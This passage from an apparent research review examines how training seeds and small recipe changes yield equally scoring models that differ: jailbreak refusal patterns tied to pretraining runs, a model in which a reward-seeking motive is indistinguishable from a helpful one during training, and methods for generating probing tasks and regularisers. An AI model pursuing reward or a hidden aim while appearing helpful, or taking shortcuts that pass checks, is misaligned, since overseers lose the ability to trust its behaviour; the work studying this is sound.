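By the end of training, the models agreed closely on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they differed more than they had at the start. The larger models became similar faster, which suggests that scale helps, but all of these models are tiny by current standards and the comparison used only 4,662 tokens of English text.

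### Refusals that depend on the pretraining run

Differences between seeds can also affect safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied which harmful requests a model refuses. (A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safety training.) They took 75 models, each with 1 billion parameters, from an existing collection. Three models were pretrained on each of 25 text datasets, and these three differed only in the seed. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

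Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests. The researchers calculated how often it refused each one, then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses:

| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

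Even unrelated models had fairly similar refusal patterns, because all of them tended to refuse the plainest requests. Sharing the data added only 0.032 to the correlation, while sharing the pretraining run added another 0.173. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. The researchers could match every model to its pretraining run, out of 75 candidates, by its pattern of refusals.

A model's overall refusal rate depended more on the dataset, which accounted for 49% of the variance, than on the pretraining run (32%) or the order of the safety training (19%). A benchmark that reports only this rate would therefore miss most of the pretraining run's effect on which requests a model refuses.

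Repeating pretraining with the same seed did not reproduce the pattern. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice, with the same initial weights and data order. Models from the three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset and 0.985 for models that shared a single run. Tiny differences in the hardware's calculations, which the seed doesn't control, were apparently enough to produce a different pattern, as changing one weight was in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues. Publishing a recipe and its seed therefore doesn't allow others to recreate the same model's behaviour.

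The repeated runs used only one of the 25 datasets, and no model in the study had more than 1 billion parameters or went through reinforcement learning. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, models from the same run were again more alike than models from different runs.

### Two motives with the same reward

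An agent might complete a coding task to help the user or to earn a high reward. If the reward depends only on the finished code, the agent earns the same reward with either motive. Geodesic modelled this case by replacing the actions in its softmax policy with motives. For each attempt, the agent draws one motive at random, and the motive determines how likely the agent is to complete the task. Training then adjusts the probabilities of the motives.

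Both motives lead to the same actions in training, so the calculation is the same as for two equally good actions. The motive that is more likely at the start keeps becoming more likely.

Suppose that the helpful motive and the reward-seeking motive always complete the task in training, while a third, ineffective motive always fails. In new situations, the helpful motive still succeeds but the reward-seeking one fails. Agent A starts with probabilities of 0.11 for the helpful motive, 0.09 for the reward-seeking motive and 0.80 for the ineffective one. Agent B starts with the first two reversed. With a step size of 0.1, their success rates are:

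| Updates (approx.) | Both agents in training | Agent A in new situations | Agent B in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| 40 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| 130 | 90% | 59% | 31% |
| 720 | 99% | 78% | 21% |
| 5,800 | 99.9% | 90% | 10% |

The training curves are identical at every update, so no analysis of the training score could distinguish the agents. Agent B also improves in new situations at first, because it replaces failure with both of the other motives. Someone who tested it in those situations after 130 updates would see progress, but further training reverses it.

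Like Geodesic's other models, this one has a single task and a separate parameter for each option. It also assumes that the motives exist before reinforcement learning begins, and that training changes how often each motive operates but never what it does. The table's figures exclude random variation from small samples.

The model's most important assumption is that both motives earn exactly the same reward. Suppose agent B has stopped failing, with the helpful motive at 10% and the reward-seeking motive at 90%, but the reward-seeking motive earns 0.98 in training from then on instead of 1. The helpful motive would recover to 50% after about 3,300 more updates. Geodesic raises the similar possibility that an agent with a hidden aim sometimes acts on it during training and loses reward, which would favour the honest motive even if it started out rare. The model is therefore most worrying when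 the motives lead to exactly the same behaviour throughout training.

Barzdukas and colleagues trained a two-persona language model designed to fit these assumptions. Each persona answered questions under its own label and refused the same questions under the other's. Reinforcement learning on one label raised accuracy under that label and reduced it to zero under the other, and training on the second label did the reverse. The model could answer in both cases, so training had changed which persona responded. However, the researchers don't expect natural failures to look much like this.

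### When hidden differences matter

These results support the argument that a training recipe can reach the same score every time and still produce agents that are not equally trustworthy. Training favours whatever raises the score, and several solutions may raise it equally. Chance or a minor setting can then determine which solution a run finds, which is a problem if the solutions behave differently in situations that matter.

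Critics can accept most of this and still object that the differences rarely matter in practice. The best evidence for this objection is in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023). Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on 10,000 test images. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

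Almost all the variation came from borderline images, and whether a run got one of them right was nearly independent of whether it got the others right. Full independence would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Real differences in quality between runs therefore had a standard deviation of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points. Jordan found a similar value for classifiers trained on a much larger image collection.

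This is strong evidence that seeds make little difference to average accuracy when training is stable and the new images resemble the old ones. Jordan also reports that accuracy varied more outside those conditions. When the larger classifiers had to recognise sketches instead of photographs, the standard deviation rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points. For one language model whose fine-tuning was unstable, the standard deviation was 2.08 points.

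A standard deviation of 0.257 points would rarely matter to a user, but the 2.4 points on pixelated photographs could. The size of the hidden differences thus depends on how the new situation differs from training, and the ordinary test score is of little use in predicting it.

Models with equal average scores can also disagree about individual cases. Pairs of the 50 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs of objects in less typical settings. This matters little to someone who sorts a million pictures and cares only about the total number of errors, but it matters more to a patient whose diagnosis depends on one picture.

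For each model, Chang and colleagues picked out the tenth of requests it was least likely to refuse. Models from other runs on the same data answered those requests only about 7% less often, so the average risk was similar. But when one model almost always answered a particular request, a model from another run did so only 61% of the time, compared with 75% for a model from the same run. A developer who fixes the failures found in one model therefore can't assume that the next model will have the same ones.

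Most of this evidence comes from models that answer separate questions. Independent errors that cancel out for a classifier may accumulate for an agent, because an agent's actions affect what it faces next. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

Developers who know which unfamiliar situations matter can test every trained agent in them, as D'Amour and colleagues did with altered photographs. If they don't know, they first have to search for tasks on which agents with equal scores behave differently.

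## Generating tasks automatically to expose differences between learners

Developers who want to know how agents with equal scores differ need probing tasks, whose only purpose is to expose a weakness or a difference between learners. Researchers can build these tasks by hand or have a program search for them. A search can cover far more tasks, but it can also find differences that are due only to chance.

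### Tasks built by hand

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents small diagnostic tasks for programs that learn from human demonstrations or preferences. Each task tests for one fault. In the simplest pair, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task, so the agent should keep moving between the two states, and −1 in the other, so it should end the episode.

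Three implementations of one algorithm, which rewards an agent for behaving like an expert, failed on different tasks. Two matched the expert when the agent should stay but did worse than random when it should leave. The third had the opposite fault. Many such programs wrongly give the final state a value of zero, so the agent prefers to stay if the learned rewards are positive and to leave if they are negative. A faulty program can therefore look perfect on a task where its bias happens to be correct.

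Another task tests exploration by requiring the agent to choose correctly between two options ten times in a row. One mistake means no reward, so a random agent succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Freire and colleagues used this task and others to compare small changes to a method that learns from preferences. Taking a random action 10% of the time while collecting attempts gave the most stable results. A bonus for exploring helped on the ten-choice task but did badly on two tasks with very many states.

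The Behaviour Suite, by Osband and colleagues, applies the same approach to ordinary reinforcement learning. Hand-built tasks run quickly and give results that are easy to interpret, but the designer has to suspect a fault before building a test for it.

### Searching for tasks with high regret

Generating tasks at random is easiest, but random obstacles in a maze rarely form the long corridors that make navigation hard. A generator could instead learn to build mazes in which the agent earns as little reward as possible. However, the simplest such maze has a wall all the way around the goal, so no agent can learn anything from it.

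Regret avoids this problem. It is the return an agent could have obtained on a task minus the return it did obtain. Suppose an agent can cross an open room but gets stuck at any wall:

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One wall to walk around | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long winding corridor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

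A generator that minimises the agent's return scores the last three mazes equally. One that maximises regret builds the maze with a single wall, which is the easiest maze that the agent fails. Once the agent can walk around walls, its regret on that maze is zero, and the generator has to build a harder one.

The best possible return is usually unknown. PAIRED, a method from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimates it with a second agent. The generator places the start, the goal and the obstacles one at a time. The agent in training, called the protagonist, and a second agent, the antagonist, then each attempt the maze several times. The estimate is

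regret ≈ antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

The generator and the antagonist both receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. If the maze is impossible, both agents earn nothing and so does the generator.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. At such an equilibrium, the protagonist also solves every solvable task, provided that rewards clearly separate success from failure and some single policy can solve all those tasks. But training may not reach an equilibrium. In practice, the protagonists solved two difficult hand-designed mazes in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against a return-minimising generator solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random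 mazes solved neither.

PAIRED's estimate of regret has a serious flaw as a measure of the difference between two learners, because it compares one agent's best attempt with the other's average. Suppose two identical agents each solve a maze half the time and each get four attempts. The antagonist has a 94% chance of solving it at least once, for a best return of 1, while the protagonist's average return is 0.5, so the estimated regret averages about 0.44 even though the agents don't differ. This does little harm in training, since a maze that an agent solves only half the time is worth practising. The estimate also misses any weakness that both agents share, because a solvable maze that neither can solve gets the same score as an impossible one.

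*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which produces new tasks without training a generator. It stores tasks with high estimated regret, makes small random edits to them, such as adding or removing a block, and keeps the edited versions that also score high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produced mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than the competing methods did. Its agents solved nearly all of the unfamiliar test mazes, while the next best method, which selects from random mazes without editing them, solved less than 80%.

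Parker-Holder and colleagues assume that regret changes smoothly as a task changes, so that tasks similar to a high-regret task tend to have high regret too. That assumption is weakest where performance changes sharply. For example, one extra block can seal off a goal and reduce the regret to zero. If an agent fails only in a narrow range of tasks, small edits are unlikely to reach those tasks unless the search starts nearby.

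### What common regret estimates miss

Methods without a second agent, such as ACCEL, estimate regret from the agent's own predictions, commonly in one of two ways. Positive value loss averages the agent's advantages over an attempt, counting negative ones as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's value estimate at each step from its best return so far on the task, then averages the differences over the attempt.

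Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that both estimates are too low for the hardest tasks. For example, a maze might have a locked door between the agent and the goal, and a key somewhere else. An agent that has never needed a key expects a return of 0.6, wanders about and fails. Nothing goes better than it expected, so its positive value loss is zero. Its best return so far is also zero, so the second estimate is negative. The maze is solvable and its true regret is high, but it scores no higher than an unsolvable maze. Both estimates give higher scores to mazes that the agent already solves fairly often.

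Their replacement identifies moments when the agent was in a better position than its policy normally reaches. Suppose the agent's expected return is 0.3 at the start, and it later reaches a point worth 0.7 after discounting. If the maze is deterministic and the value estimates are correct, a policy that repeats those moves can get at least 0.7, so the agent's regret is at least 0.4.

Learned values can be too high, though, which would give impossible mazes high scores. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. This also removes solvable mazes on which the agent always fails, which may be the most important ones for finding weaknesses.

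In mazes with keys and doors, averaged over eight runs, selecting random mazes by the new score worked much better than selecting them by either older estimate, both of which worked very badly. In larger mazes, where a random layout seldom requires the key, a trained generator that builds the maze while the agent explores it did even better, but training took about four times as long.

All these scores depend on the agent's value estimates, so two agents that perform equally well on a task can get different scores because one has higher estimates. A comparison between learners should therefore use the returns they actually obtain.

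### Regret for learning algorithms

The scores so far describe one agent at one moment. To compare recipes, researchers need to know what each recipe produces after training. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, introduced a score for this purpose:

algorithmic regret = final return with the reference algorithm − final return with the tested algorithm

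If agents trained with the reference algorithm end with a return of 0.8 on a task and those trained with the tested algorithm end with 0.3, the algorithmic regret is 0.5. If neither learns the task, the regret is zero.

Their method, GROOVE, uses this score to improve a learning algorithm that is itself a neural network. The network reads an agent's recent experience and outputs the updates to its policy, in place of a formula that a person wrote. The reference is advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method. GROOVE repeats the following steps:

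1. It picks a small grid world, either a new random one or one from a store of 4,000 with high scores. The worlds differ in size, walls, episode length, and the number and behaviour of the objects that give rewards.
2. It trains a new agent from scratch with the learned algorithm and another with A2C.
3. It compares their final returns and uses the difference to decide whether the world belongs in the store.

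An outer loop continually adjusts the learned algorithm so that the agents it trains do better. Each score requires complete training runs, whereas PAIRED needs only a few attempts by existing agents. Because of this extra computation, Jackson and colleagues used only simple worlds that run quickly.

They compared algorithmic regret with four other ways of choosing worlds, using ten seeds for each, and tested on four simplified Atari games that the learned algorithm had not encountered before. Algorithmic regret gave the highest average on all four. Random choice, positive value loss, and a variant that counts surprises in both directions were each significantly worse on at least two games. Positive value loss did worse than random choice on most of the games.

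More surprisingly, algorithmic regret also beat true regret on every game. True regret is known in a grid world because the best possible return can be calculated exactly. Jackson and colleagues hypothesize that it did worse because it ignores training time. It can rank a world highest for having an excellent solution that no algorithm could find in the updates available. A2C has to learn under the same limits, so a world where it succeeds must be learnable.

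They tested this hypothesis by changing the reference. A2C worked best as the reference on all four games, followed by PPO, while an optimal expert and a random agent both did worse. PPO learned less well than A2C in these grid worlds, so it was probably worse at identifying difficult but learnable ones. The learned algorithm can also represent A2C's update rule but not PPO's, so a world that only PPO can learn may require something the learned algorithm can't do. These results fit the hypothesis, but comparing four references can't rule out other explanations.

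Algorithmic regret is the best of these scores for near-identical learners, because either recipe can serve as the reference for the other. The search has to run in both directions, because a task on which the reference does worse gets a negative score and is discarded. The search also needs more runs than GROOVE used, because GROOVE scores a world as soon as a single agent finishes training.

### Tests for language-model agents

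The agent's position is enough to check whether it has solved a maze, but a task for a language-model agent needs instructions, working software and a program that decides whether the result is right, and any of these can be faulty.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to build new versions of benchmark tasks that an agent has failed. The system accepts a version only if a reference solution passes and taking no action fails. A second session of the same model then reviews the instructions and the checker for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers.

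Over 1,451 rounds of building, the first check rejected 349 candidates and the reviewer rejected another 638. The most common fault, present in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work. The researchers still found faults when they inspected 20 accepted tasks by hand. One had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguous format.

The system collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. Some agents planned an action but never carried it out, and others kept researching until time ran out without writing the required file.

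Huang and colleagues also tested the proposed causes of the agents' apparent weaknesses. For each explanation, the system tried to build at least three "sibling" tasks with the same suspected trigger but a different subject, dataset or file format. For example, if an agent failed to save a spreadsheet after analysing it, a sibling might ask for a database query and a saved report. Among the 94 explanations with at least three siblings, the weakness recurred in none of the siblings for 48 and in at least two thirds of them for only 20.

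The number of weaknesses such a search finds is a poor way to compare agents. The failures of GLM-5, a model from Z.AI, fell into 35 groups and those of its successor, GLM-5.2, into 6, but each search had built its own tasks and gone to its own depth. When both models attempted the same tasks 18 times, the difference in failure rates was well within chance (p = 0.45). The drop from 35 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models, though 18 attempts could easily miss a moderate improvement.

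*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for agents that operate desktop programs such as spreadsheets and image editors. It starts with 100 existing tasks and makes them harder over four rounds, guided by three models' results. Each task has a checker that judges whether an attempt succeeded. To validate the checker, one agent produces a finished version of the task, and the checker must accept this version and reject the starting state. A separate agent audits whether the finished version meets the instructions. People who reviewed 400 attempts by one model agreed with the checkers' verdicts 84% of the time.

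The average score of five models fell from 60.6 in the first round to 47.5 in the fourth. Scores fell by an average of 13.4 points for the three models used to guide the changes to the tasks, and by 12.7 points for the two that were not, so the tasks became harder in general and not only for the three models that guided the changes.

However, the harder tasks did not separate the models better. The best model completed 21 percentage points more than the worst on the original tasks, but only 6 points more by the fourth round. Wang and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences within individual programs, where the order of two models could reverse by 20 to 37 points. Some gaps of that size could arise by chance, because each of the eight programs had only 7 to 18 tasks and ten pairs of models to compare.

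### Agents that fail at easier games

An agent can fail a harder task simply because it is harder, so Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used easier ones in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 hand-designed variations of Atari games, made by changing values in the game's memory while it runs. In the game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still.

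They tested agents from several algorithms on about 30 variations of 17 games, without further training. Every algorithm's average score dropped substantially. About 130 people then played 15 of the games and one variation of each, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations. IMPALA, the deep-learning algorithm whose agents coped best, lost more than half its score on 10 of them.

Pong gives an idea of why. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can play well by watching that paddle instead of the ball. In one variation, the computer's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball. This makes the game no harder for someone who watches the ball, but an agent that relies on the paddle loses its cue.

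The comparison favours people over the agents in two ways. People had already practised on the original game and could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' weights were fixed. Delfosse and colleagues also picked the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, which makes the agents' drop in performance look larger than it would on a random selection. The drop across the wider set of variations is therefore more reliable evidence.

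HackAtari gives good evidence that these agents rely on shortcuts, but weaker evidence about their sensitivity to design. Nearly all the algorithms failed in the same way, so the fault may not depend on the seed or on small changes to the training recipe. To connect it with fragility, researchers would have to show that some agents trained with the same recipe learn the shortcut and others don't.

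### How a search exaggerates differences

A search that tries many tasks and reports the largest difference will find one even between two equally good recipes. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, and a researcher trains five agents with each recipe on every task. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of

0.2 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.13

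On most tasks the difference will be small. But the largest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 0.41. The table gives the largest difference to expect in favour of one of the recipes when no real difference exists:

| Tasks searched | 5 runs per recipe | 20 runs per recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
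| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

All-or-nothing outcomes make the problem worse. If two recipes each have an even chance of learning a task in any run, and each is run five times, the probability that one succeeds every time and the other never does is 2 in 1,024. This will therefore happen by chance on about two of every 1,000 such tasks. A generator that searches for tasks at the limit of what a learner can do will tend to collect these cases.

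Selection also inflates real differences. If the true difference between the recipes varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest measured difference among 1,000 tasks would be about 0.52, of which about 0.20 would be real.

The first control is to train both recipes again on the selected task with fresh seeds and exclude the search runs from the result. In the last example, the two recipes would differ by about 0.20 on average in the new runs. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 16 new runs per recipe, by the usual calculation for comparing two averages.

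New attempts by the same trained agents are not enough, because they can confirm only that those agents differ, not that the recipes do.

The second control is a pair of learners that differ only in their seeds. The researcher runs the entire search on this pair, with the same generator and the same number of tasks and runs, and records the largest difference. This control matters most when the generator learns as it goes, because it then follows up promising differences, including those due to luck. The tasks are then no longer independent, so the table above doesn't apply. If the researcher runs the control search 19 times, with new seeds each time, and the real pair differs no more than the control pairs do, the real pair has only a 5% chance of producing the largest of the 20 differences.

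Generated tasks could plausibly reveal fragile design choices, but the studies of automatic search described here don't test this directly. None of them took two recipes that differ in one small setting, searched for tasks that separate them, and checked the result against a pair that differs only in its seeds.

The closest evidence comes from Freire and colleagues and from PAIRED. Freire and colleagues compared small changes to one recipe, with 15 seeds for each, but only on a few tasks they had built in advance. PAIRED's two agents both learn with PPO, so they differ by little more than their random seeds, yet its generator was still rewarded enough to build harder and harder mazes. PAIRED's estimate of regret is positive even for identical agents, so a search can easily end up rewarding differences that do not exist.

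### Training on the tasks that a search finds

If a search finds a real weakness, the obvious remedy is to train on the tasks that expose it. GROOVE trains a learning algorithm this way, and the results are mostly encouraging. Jackson and colleagues compared it with the same kind of learned algorithm trained on random grid worlds. The two did about equally well on the easier half of a set of new grid worlds, but the version trained on random worlds scored below 75% of A2C's score on nearly three times as many worlds as GROOVE did.

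The benefit extended to very different tasks. After training only on grid worlds, GROOVE had the higher average on 39 of 57 Atari games and the ordinary version on 17, with one tie. On four games from another collection, GROOVE did better on two, worse on one and tied on one. Both versions scored well below the best hand-designed algorithms on Atari.

A separate experiment suggests that the choice of tasks caused the improvement. Training on a fixed set of worlds with high algorithmic regret gave better results on the simplified Atari games than training on the same number of random worlds. The advantage shrank as the sets grew, because a larger set has to include worlds with lower regret.

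These experiments measured how well agents perform on new tasks, but not whether the improved algorithm varies less between seeds or works with a wider range of settings.

Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, report less encouraging results for image classifiers that learn to recognise five new kinds of object from a handful of labelled pictures. They searched for the pictures that gave the lowest and highest accuracy. To find the worst, they started with random pictures, tried 400 candidates for one kind of object, kept the one that lowered accuracy most, and moved on to the next kind. All the pictures were ordinary and unaltered.

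One of the best systems averaged 70.8% accuracy when given a single picture of each of five kinds. The search found sets of pictures that gave 5.3%, well below the 20% expected from guessing, and others that gave 87.7%. Each accuracy was measured on 1,000 test pictures, so its random error was about 1.4 percentage points, and even the most extreme of several thousand measurements would be off by only five or six points. Selecting the most extreme results therefore explains little of the difference. The search found a real weakness, but a rare one, since choosing one picture from each of five sets of 400 allows about 10 trillion combinations.

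Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun then adapted a popular robust training method to this problem, but it did not remove the sensitivity. Using more pictures helped a little. With ten pictures of each kind, the average accuracy was 87.1%, but the worst sets gave 22.2%, barely better than guessing.

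## Regularisers and other changes meant to make training less fragile

A robust training method did not fix the image classifiers' sensitivity to their example pictures, but researchers can change training in many other ways. Most of these changes are regularisers, which are terms, constraints or layers that restrict how a learner can change or what it can represent. Papers often describe the results as more "stable" or "robust", but these words can mean several things.

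Take again the recipe whose runs score 800 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 560. A change to it could help in three ways:

- **A higher average.** If the successful runs now score 900, the average rises to 630, but 30% of runs still fail.
- **Fewer failed runs.** If only 10% of runs fail, the average rises to 720, although the successful runs are no better than before.
- **A wider range of settings that work.** The scores at the best learning rate stay the same, but the recipe now also works at much higher and lower rates.

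A change can raise an agent's typical score without making its results much more consistent across runs. Tanaka and Mahmood compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, using 100 runs on each of five Atari games. By the end of training, Rainbow's median score was 72% of the possible range, compared with 21% for DQN. The gap between Rainbow's 5th and 95th percentiles was 21% of that range, only slightly smaller than DQN's 24%.

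Some methods instead aim to make a trained agent less sensitive to noise or small disturbances. This can be valuable even if training fails as often as before.

### Normalisation layers

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) showed in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* that a small change to a network can prevent many failed runs when an agent learns to control simulated robots from camera images. They chose five tasks on which results varied especially widely and trained 40 agents on each. On a task where a two-legged robot had to learn to walk, most runs succeeded, but several had learned nothing halfway through training, and most of those never recovered. The average score was 769 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 350. Nine runs scoring about 130 and 31 scoring about 960 would give nearly the same figures.

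The researchers first ruled out several explanations for the variation between runs. Pairs of runs that shared only their initial weights and first experiences had almost uncorrelated scores, so an unlucky start was not the main cause. Replacing some of a good agent's actions with random ones lowered its score gradually, so the task did not require great precision. Starting with an image-processing network that had already learned useful features left the variation almost unchanged.

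They found the problem in the last step of the policy network. For each joint, the network computes a number x, which tanh squeezes to between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh(x)², which is 0.42 at x = 1, 0.01 at x = 3 and 0.0002 at x = 5. The gradient for the policy's weights is proportional to this slope, so the policy hardly learns once x is large. All the runs seemed to start in this saturated state. Most escaped, but in failed runs the actions stayed near their limits throughout training.

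Penultimate normalisation makes saturation less likely. The last layer computes x as a weighted sum of the features f from the layer before. The method first divides f by its length:

x = w · f / |f|

However large the features become, x can't exceed the length of the weight vector w. Bjorck and colleagues compared this with other changes, using ten runs per task. The figures below are averages over the five tasks:

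| Change | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 |
| Penultimate normalisation of policy and value networks | 568 | 92 |
| Layer normalisation, which gives a layer's values a standard mean and spread | 507 | 142 |
| Penalty on large x | 468 | 100 |
| Strict limit on gradient size | 351 | 188 |
| Spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch differences between inputs | 279 | 105 |

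Spectral normalisation reduced the variation by 42%, but it also lowered the average by 31%, so the smaller variation was not an improvement.

Bjorck and colleagues then combined penultimate normalisation, the penalty on large x and an extra training signal for the image-processing network. In 40 new runs of the walking task, the average rose to 964 and the standard deviation fell to 6. A standard deviation that small means no run can have been more than about 39 points from the average, so none failed. The true failure rate could still be as high as 7%. Across 21 tasks, the average standard deviation fell by more than half, but the new agent did worse than the original on two of them.

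This is strong evidence of a higher average and fewer failed runs, but there is less evidence about the range of settings under which the agent can learn. The researchers report that the new agent could also learn with a larger learning rate.

The benefit doesn't carry over to every algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood added layer normalisation, penultimate normalisation or both to PPO and SAC, with 100 runs on each of 59 tasks. In PPO, normalisation generally narrowed the percentile range or raised the median, especially when they used both kinds. In SAC, the range mostly stayed the same or grew.

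SAC's reward for varied actions may already discourage saturation, which would explain why normalisation did little for SAC. Bjorck and colleagues mention earlier work in which saturation hindered exploration after researchers removed this reward, but the new experiment didn't test this explanation.

Tanaka and Mahmood kept each algorithm's default settings, so their results don't show whether normalisation widens the range of settings that work. A change that improves performance can also narrow that range. When Adkins and colleagues rescaled PPO's advantages, its score after tuning rose, but so did its sensitivity to hyperparameters.

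### Training for the worst nearby policy

Sharpness-aware training looks for a policy whose neighbours also perform well. If J(p) is the performance of policy p, ordinary training tries to maximise J(p), while sharpness-aware training tries to maximise

the lowest J(q) among all policies q close to p

Suppose one policy scores 100, but a slight change to it can reduce the score to 40. Another scores 95, and no equally slight change reduces its score below 90. Ordinary training favours the first policy, while sharpness-aware training favours the second.

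This could make training less fragile, because an unlucky update would do less damage. However, the neighbours in the formula are policies that behave slightly differently, not agents trained with slightly different recipes. Training may still reach a policy with good neighbours with only some seeds.

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, applied the idea to agents that must earn rewards while avoiding costs, such as falling over. Each update has four steps:

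1. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction of improvement.
2. Move the weights temporarily in the direction that should hurt performance most, while keeping the average KL divergence from the current policy below a limit d.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

The procedure makes the agent more cautious about rare actions. Mani and colleagues derived its effect for a policy that draws actions from a bell curve. In their example, an action three standard deviations from the mean has about 30% more influence than usual if it turns out badly and 24% less if it turns out well. The influence of an action one standard deviation from the mean changes by only about 1%.

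That caution is useful when rare actions are dangerous, but it could be harmful when the agent needs to learn a rare action, as in the puzzle experiments, where successful switches to the hammer were rare. Mani and colleagues did not test such a task.

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing algorithms for safe learning and trained five agents for each combination of algorithm and task. On all four tasks, SHAPO raised returns, lowered safety costs, or both. For one algorithm, they also varied the initial weight on safety costs, and SHAPO gave a better trade-off between return and cost at every value they tried. This is some evidence that SHAPO widens the range of settings that work well, though they varied only one setting. They did not measure how often whole runs fail, and five runs per combination are too few to estimate it.

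SHAPO also has settings of its own. The researchers tried values of d between 0.00001 and 0.001, and 0.0001 was most often the best. If d is very small, the method has almost no effect, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. A second setting, for the value network, mattered much less. The researchers tuned both settings while keeping those of the original algorithms fixed, so extra tuning may explain part of the improvement. Training on one task took 100 minutes with SHAPO and 85 without it.

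Adding SHAPO to ordinary PPO helped with two simulated robots that can fall over and made little difference with one that can't. The benefit may therefore depend on whether a task has rare, severe failures to avoid.

### Penalties on policy change

With a KL penalty for drifting from a reference policy, training maximises

average reward − b × KL divergence from the reference policy

where b is the strength of the penalty. For a single decision, a standard result gives the policy that maximises this expression. It makes each action's probability proportional to

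reference probability × exp(reward / b)

Suppose the usual action earns 0.5 on average and a better one earns 1, but the reference policy chooses the better one only 0.1% of the time. The best policy then depends heavily on b:

| Penalty strength b | Final probability of the better action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 99.6% |

More training can't overcome these limits, because they apply even to the policy that is optimal under the training objective. A penalty that protects existing skills can therefore keep a rare but better skill rare. The change between b = 0.1 and b = 0.05 is smooth but steep, so the penalty introduces a new way for small design changes to have large effects.

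In the web-agent experiments, a modest KL penalty prevented a collapse but produced no gain. In the puzzle experiments of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a run with a strong KL penalty needed about 50% more successful groups to learn the rare behaviour, but could still learn it. Penalty strengths in different programs are not directly comparable with b in the table, because programs can average the penalty over tokens and attempts differently.

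Other methods try to reduce policy churn, the rapid change in an agent's preferred actions from one update to the next. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that its method reduced churn and improved learning across a range of tasks and algorithms. But some churn helps agents explore.

Schaul and colleagues measured how much churn their Atari agents needed by using a separate copy of the network to choose actions and varying how often they updated it. Updating the copy about once every 1,000 training updates kept most of the benefit for exploration, although some games benefited from more frequent updates. Updating it only once every 7,500 training updates lowered performance in some games, even though the agent still took occasional random actions. Agents therefore seem to need much less churn than training normally produces, but removing too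 much can be harmful. These experiments measured average performance in a few runs per game, not the rate of failed runs.

### Penalties on sensitivity to the state

Researchers can also restrict how strongly a policy reacts to small differences between states. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between its inputs. A small L forces the policy to act similarly in similar states. Spectral normalisation limits the constant of a single layer, and in Bjorck and colleagues' experiments it reduced both the variation in scores and the average score. A low limit may prevent an agent from reacting sharply when it needs to, such as when a robot starts to fall.

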